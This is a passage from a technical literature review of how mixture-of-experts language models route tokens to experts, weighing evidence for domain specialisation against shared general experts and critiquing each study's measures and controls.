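To find out what the committees do, the researchers suppressed them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Most of the loss came from questions the model no longer answered, whose share rose from 0.03 to at least 0.36. The researchers acknowledge that they made no comparison with equally used experts outside the committee, so the experiment may only show that a model breaks when it loses the experts with the most weight. They also found that committee experts respond across domains to words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose", and to "the", "a" and "in". They read this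 as a sign that the committee controls reasoning and syntax, but experts that specialise in common words would produce the same list. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to coding or multi-step reasoning.

### General experts and domain experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also found that general experts dominate, but they paid more attention to the exceptions. They ran Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on three datasets, none for code: EmotionLines (lines from television scripts, labelled by emotion), MMLU, and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems).

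They score an expert's attachment to a domain as

S = (1 − H) × A

A is the share of the domain's inputs on which the expert runs, and H is meant to capture the router's uncertainty about choosing it. H is the average of −p log p over the inputs, where p is the expert's weight among those selected. This term can't exceed about 0.37 with natural logarithms, so 1 − H stays between about 0.63 and 1. The score therefore mostly follows A and is best read as a slightly modified selection frequency. Oddly, the adjustment also gives an expert with a weight of 0.02 a higher certainty (1 − H) than one with a weight of 0.73, at 0.92 compared with 0.77.

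By this measure, most experts in all three models ran at roughly the expected rate on every domain, and only a minority ran much more often than expected on one of them. Hu and colleagues found that domain experts played a larger role in emotion and mathematics than in MMLU. This is to be expected because MMLU covers 57 subjects, and an expert that runs unusually often on law would look unremarkable when its use is averaged over all of them.

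Mixtral had the most pronounced differences between experts, which seems to contradict the two papers from 2024. Part of the reason may be that television dialogue and arithmetic word problems are narrower and more uniform than the large document collections those papers used. Hu and colleagues also based their claim about Mixtral on experts with especially low scores, meaning that the router selects them unusually rarely on some domain. Such low use is a kind of domain sensitivity, but it doesn't identify an expert that mathematics depends on.

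The study separately identifies "driver" experts by disturbing the router's scores and measuring how much the model's output changes. These experts were most influential in the middle layers. On MMLU they were associated with words such as "what", "how", "because" and "therefore", while domain experts were associated with "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty". This resembles a division between reasoning and knowledge, but it is much less clear in mathematics, where "sum" and "average" appear on both lists. Hu and colleagues also tested routing by experiment, rather than by counting, and found that adjusting the weights of both types of expert changed accuracy.

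### Predicting the subject from routing

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, found that it is easy to tell from the routing what a text is about, at least in OLMoE. This should be hard if a common core handled everything. Avinash gave the model 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and had it generate 32 tokens per prompt. He then counted how often each expert ran in each layer and divided by the total for that layer. With 16 layers of 64 experts, this gives a list of 1,024 numbers per prompt, called a routing signature.

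The study compares signatures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no experts in common. The average was 0.84 for prompts in the same category and 0.62 for prompts in different categories. A simulation that drew experts at random, with the same number of selections per layer, gave a similarity between the two. Random routing makes signatures fairly similar because the counts even out over many tokens. Prompts from different categories were less alike than random routing would make them, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

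A linear classifier identified the category of prompts it hadn't seen with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The categories differed most in the deeper layers, with a peak around layer 13. When Avinash reduced the signatures to two dimensions, stories were clearly apart from the rest, and code and mathematics formed separate but partly adjacent clusters.

Eighty prompts is a small sample, and Avinash claims only that routing contains information about the task. This is expected, since a request for a Python function and a request for a story produce different hidden states. Avinash stresses that the classifier is not given the words, but it may have recognised vocabulary indirectly, because expert selections alone are enough to reconstruct most of a short text. A useful control would be to train the same classifier on word counts. If it did equally well, the 92.5% figure would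 be little evidence of how the model processes different tasks.

### Differences between model families

In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared larger and more recent models: three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, DeepSeek-R1 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. They used nine datasets, including competition mathematics, law, medicine, finance and two sets of coding tasks. Unlike most studies of this kind, they recorded routing for the tokens the models generated, up to 1,024 per answer.

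Two of their measures are relevant here. *Routing specialization* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a domain's distribution of expert use and an even one, averaged over layers:

specialisation = Σᵢ pᵢ log (N pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and N is the number of experts. The measure is zero if the domain uses all experts equally. *Domain isolation* is one minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's expert use and that of the other domains.

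| Model | Specialisation, mathematics | Specialisation, code (two sets) | Isolation, mathematics | Isolation, code (two sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.44, 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54, 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.67 | 0.64, 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.41, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.74 | 0.64, 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44, 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36, 0.40 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.35 | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.34, 0.39 |

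If the logarithms are natural, 0.67 means that Qwen3-30B-Thinking's routing on mathematics is as concentrated as an even spread over about 66 of its 128 experts, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.24 corresponds to about 201 of 256. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that Qwen models are modular, but that DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 spread the work more widely.

However, the two measures aren't independent. Any two nearly even distributions have a cosine similarity close to 1, so a model that spreads its tokens evenly will have low isolation almost automatically. The difference between families may partly reflect how strictly the developers balanced the load. Isolation also averages over all the other datasets, so the figure for mathematics doesn't show whether its expert use is more like that for code or for law.

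The comparison between Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking is probably the most relevant to reasoning, because the Thinking model writes out long deliberations before answering. Its specialisation was higher on eight of the nine datasets, which the paper emphasises, but its isolation was lower on seven and only 0.01 higher on the two medical ones. So the Thinking model generally concentrates its routing more within a domain, but on experts that other domains also use. A common core for reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would the text itself, because the Thinking model deliberates in much the same everyday English about every subject. Separating the two explanations would require running both models on identical text.

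To rule out syntax as an explanation, Wang, Lu and colleagues recalculated their measures for the largest Qwen model using only proper nouns and technical terms. Specialisation fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.15, so function words don't drive the result, but technical terms are the words that differ most between subjects. The paper doesn't explain why 2.34 is far outside the range of 0.49 to 0.99 in its main results for the same model. The ordering of the model families is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

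### How a common core and domain preferences can coexist

A layer can use mostly the same experts for every subject, and its selections can still identify the subject clearly. Suppose it runs eight experts per token. Six are always the same, and the other two are a separate pair for each of mathematics, code and prose. Three quarters of all selections then go to the common experts. Any two domains share six of ten distinct experts, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6, and their cosine similarity is 0.75. Yet a classifier can identify the domain every time from the two experts that vary. Researchers will therefore report a common core if they measure overlap but specialisation if they train a classifier.

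The standing committee study has both features by design. Before searching for a committee, it keeps only domains whose questions are routed more like each other than like questions from the nearest other domain. The committees it reports are therefore shared by domains with distinguishable routing.

Because load balancing discourages experts that run on every token, a real common core is more likely to consist of the experts that usually handle common tokens. Full stops, "so" and "the" appear in proofs, code comments and essays, and the experts that handle them will appear in the counts for all three.

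Individual experts can also be partly general and partly specialised. Zhou and colleagues compared the important neurons they had found for each domain with routing on a separate sample of text. Most experts served several domains, but the router tended to send an expert more tokens from the domains whose important neurons were unusually common in that expert. This preference was consistent but far from exclusive, with a median rank correlation between neurons and routing of 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model and domain.

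Ordinary training seems to give experts only weak preferences for a domain. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) plots each expert on a triangle according to the mix of tokens it receives, with each corner standing for one domain. Experts from normal training clustered near the centre. A training method that rewards different routing for different domains moved them towards the corners, so the architecture allows a stronger division than existing models show.

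That paper measures the share of an expert's tokens that comes from a domain, instead of the usual share of a domain's tokens that goes to the expert. The two measures can differ greatly. With equal amounts of mathematics, code and prose, an expert that runs on 20% of code tokens and 10% of mathematics and prose tokens gets half its tokens from code. An expert that runs only on code is a pure code expert by this measure, even if it runs on just 0.5% of code tokens.

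### What counting can't show

None of the four counting studies from 2026 compares routing for the same token in different domains, so an expert that seems to specialise in mathematics may only be responding to notation. They also often use one dataset per domain, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the subject from the quirks of the dataset.

Most of the inputs are also too short to contain much reasoning. The standing committee study covers one position in a multiple-choice question, and the classification study stops after 32 generated tokens. Even the 1,024 tokens in the comparison of model families may cover only the start of a reasoning model's attempt at a competition problem, before the model has anything to check.

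Coarse labels can also hide specialisation. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) breaks down the signals that reach experts into many features and describes each one. It finds that the code experts include one for Java and one for web pages, and that the mathematics experts include one for geometry and one for arithmetic and polynomials. A count that pools all code would make the Java and web-page experts look less specialised than they are. Counts also don't show what an expert contributes once it runs, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures the text that an expert receives separately from the words that its output makes more likely.

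A classifier that can identify a text's subject from its expert counts does not show that the model reasons about each subject in separate experts. In a 500-token solution, for example, the router might send 25 subject-specific symbols to special experts and all the other tokens, including every word of planning and checking, to the same experts it uses in every domain. A classifier could then identify the subject perfectly from the 25 symbols, even though the reasoning is entirely shared. High overlap between subjects can also mislead, by making separate reasoning look shared. If the common experts handle articles and punctuation, a model could share 90% of its routing across subjects and still do its mathematical and programming reasoning in separate experts within the other 10%.

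The counts make it unlikely that these models use an entirely separate set of experts for each subject. The table lists what each study measured. Because the measures differ, the results in the last column can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Model | Text | Measure | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | The Pile | Share of selections per expert | 12.5% | Similar for most topics; synthetic mathematics slightly different |
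| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMoE-1B-7B | Scientific papers, code, books, web text | Share of a domain's tokens per expert | 12.5% | Many experts far from chance on specific domains |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | As above | As above | 25% | Close to chance |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MMLU in nine domains, last token | Jaccard overlap of top experts | 0.03 to 0.07 for random sets | 0.87 on average |
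| Hu and colleagues | Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen-MoE | Television dialogue, MMLU, GSM8K | Selection frequency adjusted for certainty | Frequencies of 25%, 9.4% and 6.7% before adjustment | Most experts general, a minority favour one domain |
| Avinash | OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct | 80 prompts in four categories | Accuracy in predicting the category | 25% | 92.5% |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.6 | Generated answers on nine datasets | Domain isolation | 0 if all domains use the same experts equally often | For mathematics, 0.51 to 0.56 in Qwen3, 0.36 in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.42 in GLM-4.6 |

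## What routing responds to, from theory and matched texts

Counts of expert use don't show whether the subject, the vocabulary or the writer's habits cause the differences between domains. The router's equation narrows the possibilities a little, because it limits what a router can respond to. Experiments with matched texts narrow them further by holding the wording or the meaning fixed and changing something else.

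### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick base their argument on the fact that a router only multiplies a token's hidden state by a fixed matrix W. If two tokens have hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, their scores differ by W(hᵢ − hⱼ), which is small when the hidden states are close together. The two tokens must then get similar scores for every expert.

Their Proposition 1 turns this into a bound:

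‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Bars around a vector mean its length, and bars around a matrix mean the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states in some sample of text, and I − Π keeps the rest. The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into these two parts, multiplies each by W, and uses the fact that the sum of two vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. Most of the variation in hidden states lies along the main directions, so the last term is usually small.

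Suppose ‖WΠ‖ is 2, two tokens' hidden states are 0.1 apart along the main directions, and the last term is negligible. Each expert's score then differs by at most 0.2 between the two tokens. If the first token's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the layer runs the two highest-scoring experts, the second token must get the same two, because changes of at most 0.2 per score can't close the 0.5 gap between the second and third scores.

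Wang and colleagues checked the idea on 16 passages of web text, comparing all pairs of tokens in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores. But the bound on the difference in scores is loose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences were far below it, so it doesn't predict routing closely.

Similar scores can also produce different selections when experts are nearly tied. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states of mathematical text. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked choice changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only reorder the selected experts. Still, parts of the hidden state that seem too small to matter can affect which experts run.

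### Different hidden states can get the same scores

According to the paper's abstract, similarity of hidden states is both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity of expert use. Proposition 1 supports only sufficiency. In the same test on web text, pairs of tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had different scores and sometimes nearly the same scores.

The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B multiplies a hidden state of 2,048 numbers by a matrix with only 128 rows. Its scores therefore depend on at most 128 independent directions, and the hidden state can change along at least 1,920 others without altering any score. For example, a router with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) the same scores, 2 and 1, even though their third numbers differ.

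Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this to divide every hidden state exactly into two parts:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with W h_blind = 0

Only the visible part determines the scores, but the selected experts receive both parts. Two passages can therefore go to the same experts even when their blind parts are quite different, and the experts may process those parts differently.

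In six models, Ye and colleagues tested how much information each part contains about a token's language, identity and position in the text. The blind part contained more, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that routers largely ignore such surface features in those layers. That may be right, but the blind part also has many more dimensions (at least 15 times as many in Qwen3-30B-A3B), so it has more room for any kind of information. A feature can also influence routing even if most of the information about it is in the blind part.

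They also followed 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the top-scoring expert in each. Colons in Python type annotations, before a list or explanation, and in clock times took visibly different paths. All three are the same token, so token type can't explain the difference. But the annotations come from code and the introductory colons from prose, so the colon's function and the domain vary together. Comparing colons that introduce a list in a code comment with colons that introduce one in an essay would help separate the two.

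### Load balancing can hide the domain

Proposition 2 concerns what training does to W. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i, with the ξᵢ averaging out to zero. If μ raises the scores of some experts more than others, every token leans towards those experts and the load becomes uneven. With four experts, suppose that μ contributes 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 to their scores and the other contributions are small. The average probabilities are then about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Only when μ contributes the same amount to every score do they all equal 0.25, and in that case μ has no effect on the ranking. The balancing loss thus pushes the router to ignore whatever all tokens share.

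The proof uses a simplified balancing loss, assumes small scores and leaves out the main training objective, so Wang and colleagues expect real routers to weaken common directions rather than erase them. Their evidence only partly supports this. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the tokens' scores don't, and the router gives little weight to the direction the hidden states share. The routers in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, whose developers used bias correction instead, don't suppress the shared direction in this way. But those developers also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

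What all tokens share depends on which tokens the loss covers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most training software calculates the loss separately for each micro-batch, the handful of text sequences that one processor handles at a time. These often come from a single domain. Take four experts with k = 1, one micro-batch of code and one of prose. If code uses only experts 1 and 2 and prose only experts 3 and 4, evenly and with full probability, the loss for each micro-batch is

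4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2

If the software pools the two micro-batches before calculating the loss, each of the four experts receives a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1, the value for perfect balance. This division by domain is therefore penalised only when the loss is calculated separately for each micro-batch.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to 43 billion parameters, balancing expert use over either each micro-batch or the global batch. With micro-batch balancing, experts ran about equally often on English literature. Only a few ran slightly more often on code and mathematics, and none ran on more than 15% of tokens. With global-batch balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of mathematical tokens. The models also performed better, with the 15-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rising from 48% to 54%.

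Pooling increases both the number of tokens and their variety. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole global batch but used only as many as a micro-batch contains. Performance was almost as good as with the full global batch, so variety seems to be what matters. They reported this control for performance but not for specialisation, which they measured only through selection frequencies.

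Wang and colleagues suggest that Proposition 2 may explain the loss of specialisation. When a micro-batch contains only code, the fact that the text is code is part of μ, and the router learns to disregard it. The same fact distinguishes code tokens from the rest in a mixed batch.

If a model is balanced over micro-batches, its hidden states could clearly separate mathematics from code while its router barely responds to the difference. Its reasoning would then look more shared across domains than it is. This balancing should suppress routing by reasoning step less than routing by domain, because a solution usually contains both checking and other steps, so the signal for checking is rarely common to a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues think micro-batch balancing partly explains why studies of Mixtral and similar models found so little division by subject.

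### The same word in different contexts

The simplest matched test keeps a word the same and changes its context. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. In the first layer, the model selected mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. The pattern was similar when they moved a six-token sentence from an everyday context to a medical one. These are single examples, but they make it hard to argue that routing depends only on the token, as an earlier study of the OpenMoE model had reported. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE gave that result because it was undertrained.

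In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and better controlled version on six models, including DeepSeek-R1. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others. For each sentence, they asked the model to define the word in context and began its reply with a fixed phrase ending in that word. Because the phrase and the word are the same for both sentences in a pair, any difference in routing there must come from the earlier sentence, through attention.

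To compare models of different sizes, they correct the number of shared experts o for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If two occurrences share five experts, the score is (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.61.

In all six models, routing overlapped significantly more when the word's sense was the same. The difference was largest in the middle layers and most consistent in DeepSeek-R1. But it was small, at most around 0.06 on this scale, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be about half an expert out of eight in each layer. Most of a word's routing therefore seems to stay the same when its meaning changes.

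Olson and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the sentence and changing one word. They replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which has nearly the same meaning, or "notable", which doesn't. Routing changed less with "splendid". Both results show that meaning affects routing, though neither experiment requires the model to reason. The first experiment also only partly separates a word's sense from the subject of the sentence, because sentences that use a word in the same sense are more likely to be about similar things.

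### The same text in different languages

Translation changes nearly every token but keeps the content. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran four models on parallel passages from the FLORES-200 translation dataset, in English and 12 other languages. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens and measured how far the result diverged from that for the English version. They adjusted for routers tending to concentrate probability on fewer experts in later layers.

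For Qwen3-30B-A3B, divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between, in every language. So the middle layers sent a passage to similar experts whatever its language, even though translations share few tokens. The other models broadly followed this pattern. OLMoE, whose training data was mainly English, showed it clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

The better a model performed in a language, the closer its middle-layer routing for that language was to its routing for English. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy on questions about the same passages was between −0.95 and −0.80 in the middle layers. In gpt-oss-20b, it was between −0.60 and −0.40. A dozen languages is a small sample. Models also route related languages similarly, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that relatedness explained only a small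 part of the pattern.

They then compared general English text with mathematics problems and with medical instructions. Routing diverged most in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, although the effect was weaker. If mathematics differed from general text only in vocabulary, one would expect a pattern more like that for languages, with most of the divergence in the first and last layers. This is some evidence that routing by domain reflects content as well as vocabulary, but it isn't strong, because the mathematical, medical and general texts aren't translations of each other and differ in format, topic and purpose.

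### The same problem solved by different models

Wang and colleagues studied actual reasoning using solutions to 30 problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Sixty models, mostly reasoning models, had written the solutions, several per problem. Each of three mixture-of-experts models processed these texts, so expert use could be compared across solutions.

For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of selections and calculated the Jaccard overlap between sets. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. The pattern held in every layer.

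The 60% overlap is hard to judge by itself. If a model used all its experts equally, covering 80% of selections would take 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.8 / (2 − 0.8), or about 67%. If half the experts were enough, random sets would overlap by about 33%. Comparing the groups is more informative and suggests that who wrote a solution affects routing about as much as which problem it solves.

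Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that specialisation is hard to interpret, since one would expect solutions to the same problem to use the same experts. But different models may solve a problem by different methods, and they certainly differ in phrasing, formatting and how often they double-check. The study didn't control for any of these differences. It also used only mathematical problems, so it can't show whether mathematics and code share experts. A comparison between domains should use solutions by the same writer, because the effect of changing writers could easily be mistaken for the effect of changing domains.

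*Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) compares reasoning steps from unrelated problems and finds more routing overlap when the steps perform the same arithmetic operation. The paper identifies operations by keywords, so steps in the same category tend to share words, and the overlap may reflect the wording rather than the operation. One of its closest matches pairs two steps that divide both sides by a quantity to solve for x, in almost the same words, so a router that responded only to the phrase "divide both sides" would produce the same match.

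### When a rollout departs from its prompt

Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini three kinds of paired prompts, and routing within each pair was nearly identical until the model began to answer. Some pairs asked for different concepts in the same style, some asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and some asked for competition problems to be solved in different languages. Changing the language of the answer may alter only a few words of the prompt, but it alters almost every token of the answer. That could by itself explain why the prompt is such a poor guide to routing in the answer.

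Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon. These layers used nearly the same experts for both prompts while the model read them, but expert use diverged as the model generated its answer to the exam question.

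They suspect this comes from how gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. Its reasoning tends to open with the same few words, such as "We need to", whatever the prompt, and late layers largely prepare the next output. Removing the fixed formatting around a user's message reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without reasoning training, showed nothing comparable. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the similarity extends over the whole prompt, while only the last token directly produces the start of the answer.

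A pruning test showed that the less-used experts still matter. Wang and colleagues wrote one paragraph, found the 12 of 32 experts per layer that ran most often on it, and removed the other 20 from the last few layers. They then measured the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. With up to two layers pruned, it rose by less than 10% on prompts about four unrelated topics. It rose substantially when the text also contained an answer, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written that answer.

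Someone who studied only prompts could conclude from this that the late layers have a small common core and, wrongly, that 20 experts are dispensable. Wang and colleagues think the "standing committee" found on multiple-choice questions may likewise reflect information common to the hidden states, such as the questions' shared syntax, rather than a general reasoning component.

### Is specialisation a myth?

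Wang and colleagues found that texts from different domains use different experts, so the title of their paper, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, overstates their findings. The subtitle, which says that routing reflects geometry, "not necessarily domain expertise", is more careful. They compared 100 sequences of web text with 100 of mathematical text. Pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states, and pairs with less similar hidden states generally had less similar expert use. They reject the ideas that the router creates this division independently and that people can easily tell from routing what an expert is for.

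Routing is just as informative about reasoning when it is traced to the hidden state. If the hidden state encodes that a token belongs to a proof, or that a check is under way, and the router uses that part of the state, routing will follow the domain or the step. The theory therefore leaves two questions that neither proposition answers: whether hidden states contain the same signal for checking in mathematics and code, and whether that signal is in the part visible to the router.

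Geometry and routing are also not fully separate, because experts help shape the hidden states in later layers. Ye and colleagues found that the blind part of a hidden state, which can't affect routing in its own layer, predicted the top expert in the next layer with 65% to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the visible part. They interpret this as a sign that experts' outputs help determine the next layer's routing, although attention also changes the hidden state between layers. Qiu and colleagues changed how strongly their models specialised just by changing how they balanced the load, so specialisation doesn't depend on architecture and data alone.

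The linear argument leaves out a complication from the selection rule. In a constructed case, an expert's score rises by 1 in mathematics and by 1 during a check, and the expert runs only if its score exceeds 1.5.

| Text | Score | Runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checking | 2 | Yes |
| Mathematics, other steps | 1 | No |
| Code, checking | 1 | No |
| Code, other steps | 0 | No |

The hidden state contains the same checking signal in both domains, and checking raises the expert's score by 1 in both. The log would still show an expert that checks mathematics and never runs on code, entirely because of the cut-off. Researchers looking for domain-gated reasoning should therefore compare the scores as well as the selections, since only the scores would show how close the expert came to running on code.

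### One problem as mathematics, code and prose

Each matched test above leaves out part of what the question needs. Translations keep the content but involve no reasoning, the HMMT solutions involve reasoning but stay within one domain, and the experiments on word sense concern single words. A better test would pose one problem in three forms:

- **Mathematics:** find the smallest positive integer n for which n² > 200.
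- **Code:** a loop starts at n = 1 and adds 1 until n*n > 200; what is the final value of n?
- **Prose:** a gardener wants a square bed with more than 200 tiles; how many tiles must each side have at least?

The answer is 15 in each case. A researcher could place the sentence "14 times 14 is 196, which is too small" at the same point in all three solutions. The tokens and the reasoning step would be identical, and only the earlier context would indicate the domain. Comparing routing on that sentence would estimate I(E; D | token, step), the information that expert choice gives about domain once the token and the step are known. A second version, in which the sentence derives 196 for the first time instead of checking it, would show which experts respond to checking.

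The set would need several wordings of each form, so that the difference between domains could be compared with the effect of rewording alone. Given the HMMT result, the same model should write all the solutions. Solutions that the model writes freely would also be worth recording, because inserted sentences may read unnaturally. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed ordinary text, the routers became less confident, and lower confidence could blur real differences.

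Even then, the three forms might not call for the same reasoning. A model could trace the loop step by step in the code version and take a square root in the mathematical one. It could also begin the prose version by turning the gardener's problem into an inequality, and the rest of its reasoning would then be mathematical.

No study of routing appears to have used such a set. Wang and colleagues came closest with a pair of prompts requesting an explanation of one concept in plain and in mathematical language, but they had no code version and did not request a solution. MGSM, a benchmark that Bandarkar and colleagues use, contains the same grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, so the language varies while the reasoning and domain stay fixed.

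## What single experts respond to

Experiments with matched texts examine all the experts in a layer together. Other studies examine which inputs each expert receives and how it changes the model's output. These studies should be able to find an expert that checks work in both mathematics and code, if one exists.

### Token identity and word class

An early finding was that experts respond to the token and little else. *OpenMoE* (2024), by Fuzhao Xue and colleagues, describes a family of open models and reports "context-independent specialization", meaning that a given token mostly went to the same experts whatever text surrounded it. If all models worked this way, routing logs would contain almost no information about reasoning, because the word "so" would go to the same experts in a proof and in a recipe.

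Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, found that experts in six models specialise in parts of speech. The path a token takes through the experts predicts its part of speech with high accuracy. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a router that responded only to the token, rather than its context, would produce much the same result. Context may still matter for words such as "check", which can be a noun or a verb.

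Wang and colleagues didn't test their suspicion that OpenMoE was undertrained, but results from Lasy and colleagues show how far newer models depend on the token. They predicted each token's experts by looking up where the router had usually sent that token before, and scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall R (the share of actual selections that the prediction catches):

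F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The lookup scored 0.56 in layer 11 of OLMoE. In gpt-oss-20b it scored 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. Predicting that every expert always runs would score 0.22 in either model. So token identity explains a good deal of OLMoE's routing but much less of the routing in the middle of gpt-oss-20b.

The suspicion about OpenMoE seems to rest on the assumption that longer training makes experts specialise more by meaning. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces a measure of this, the Semantic Specialization Index. It finds that specialisation both rises and falls during training, and doesn't keep increasing as models get better. More training might therefore have changed OpenMoE's result, but not necessarily.

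### Describing experts automatically

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers. They describe them as "task experts" rather than subject specialists or simple token processors.

To find out what each expert does, they ran two million tokens from The Pile through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. They ranked the snippets by the expert's largest contribution to the hidden state at any token x in the snippet s:

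score(s) = max g(x) ‖E(x)‖

Here g(x) is the router's weight for the expert and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. They didn't rank by router weight alone because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero.

For each expert, they kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of them, along with the three tokens that the expert made most likely at each peak, and wrote a description of 3 to 12 words. In a separate step, the same model received the description and 20 other snippets, ten from the expert's remaining high-scoring ones and ten from other experts in the layer, and judged which fitted the description.

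Across 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, but even a description vague enough to fit all 20 snippets would score 0.67.

Herbst and colleagues also examined five descriptions that scored badly, two of them particularly relevant to reasoning. Gemini's description of expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 0.30, was that it handled connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical propositions. When the researchers reread the examples, they found that the expert was active in explanations and causal reasoning on any topic. References to Socrates and Murphy's law had apparently misled Gemini. Expert 54 in layer 15 of ERNIE was active where a text explains why something matters, but its description scored 0.18 because it wrongly required a preceding "this" or "that".

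Both experts resemble the general components expected if reasoning is shared across domains. The evidence for them is limited to a few dozen short snippets, with no worked problems. But these failures suggest that automatic descriptions favour conspicuous topics and phrases, which may make general experts look narrower than they are.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had Gemini write 20 sentences from the description alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", these were "the" and "room". The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word. However, only eight experts run on each token, so any selected expert that raises the target's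 score at all is in the top eight.

The router consistently selected an expert on the sentences written for that expert, which supports the descriptions. On sentences written for other experts, it left the expert out 80% of the time, but this isn't evidence of selectivity because it leaves the average OLMoE expert out on 87.5% of tokens.

### What an expert receives and what it promotes

Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE is the paper's clearest example. Its output is largest in dense LaTeX, especially on single-letter symbols such as C, k and H among nested subscripts and superscripts. The tokens it makes more likely to come next are mostly closing braces and other notation. The description of this expert as closing mathematical environments scored a perfect 1.0.

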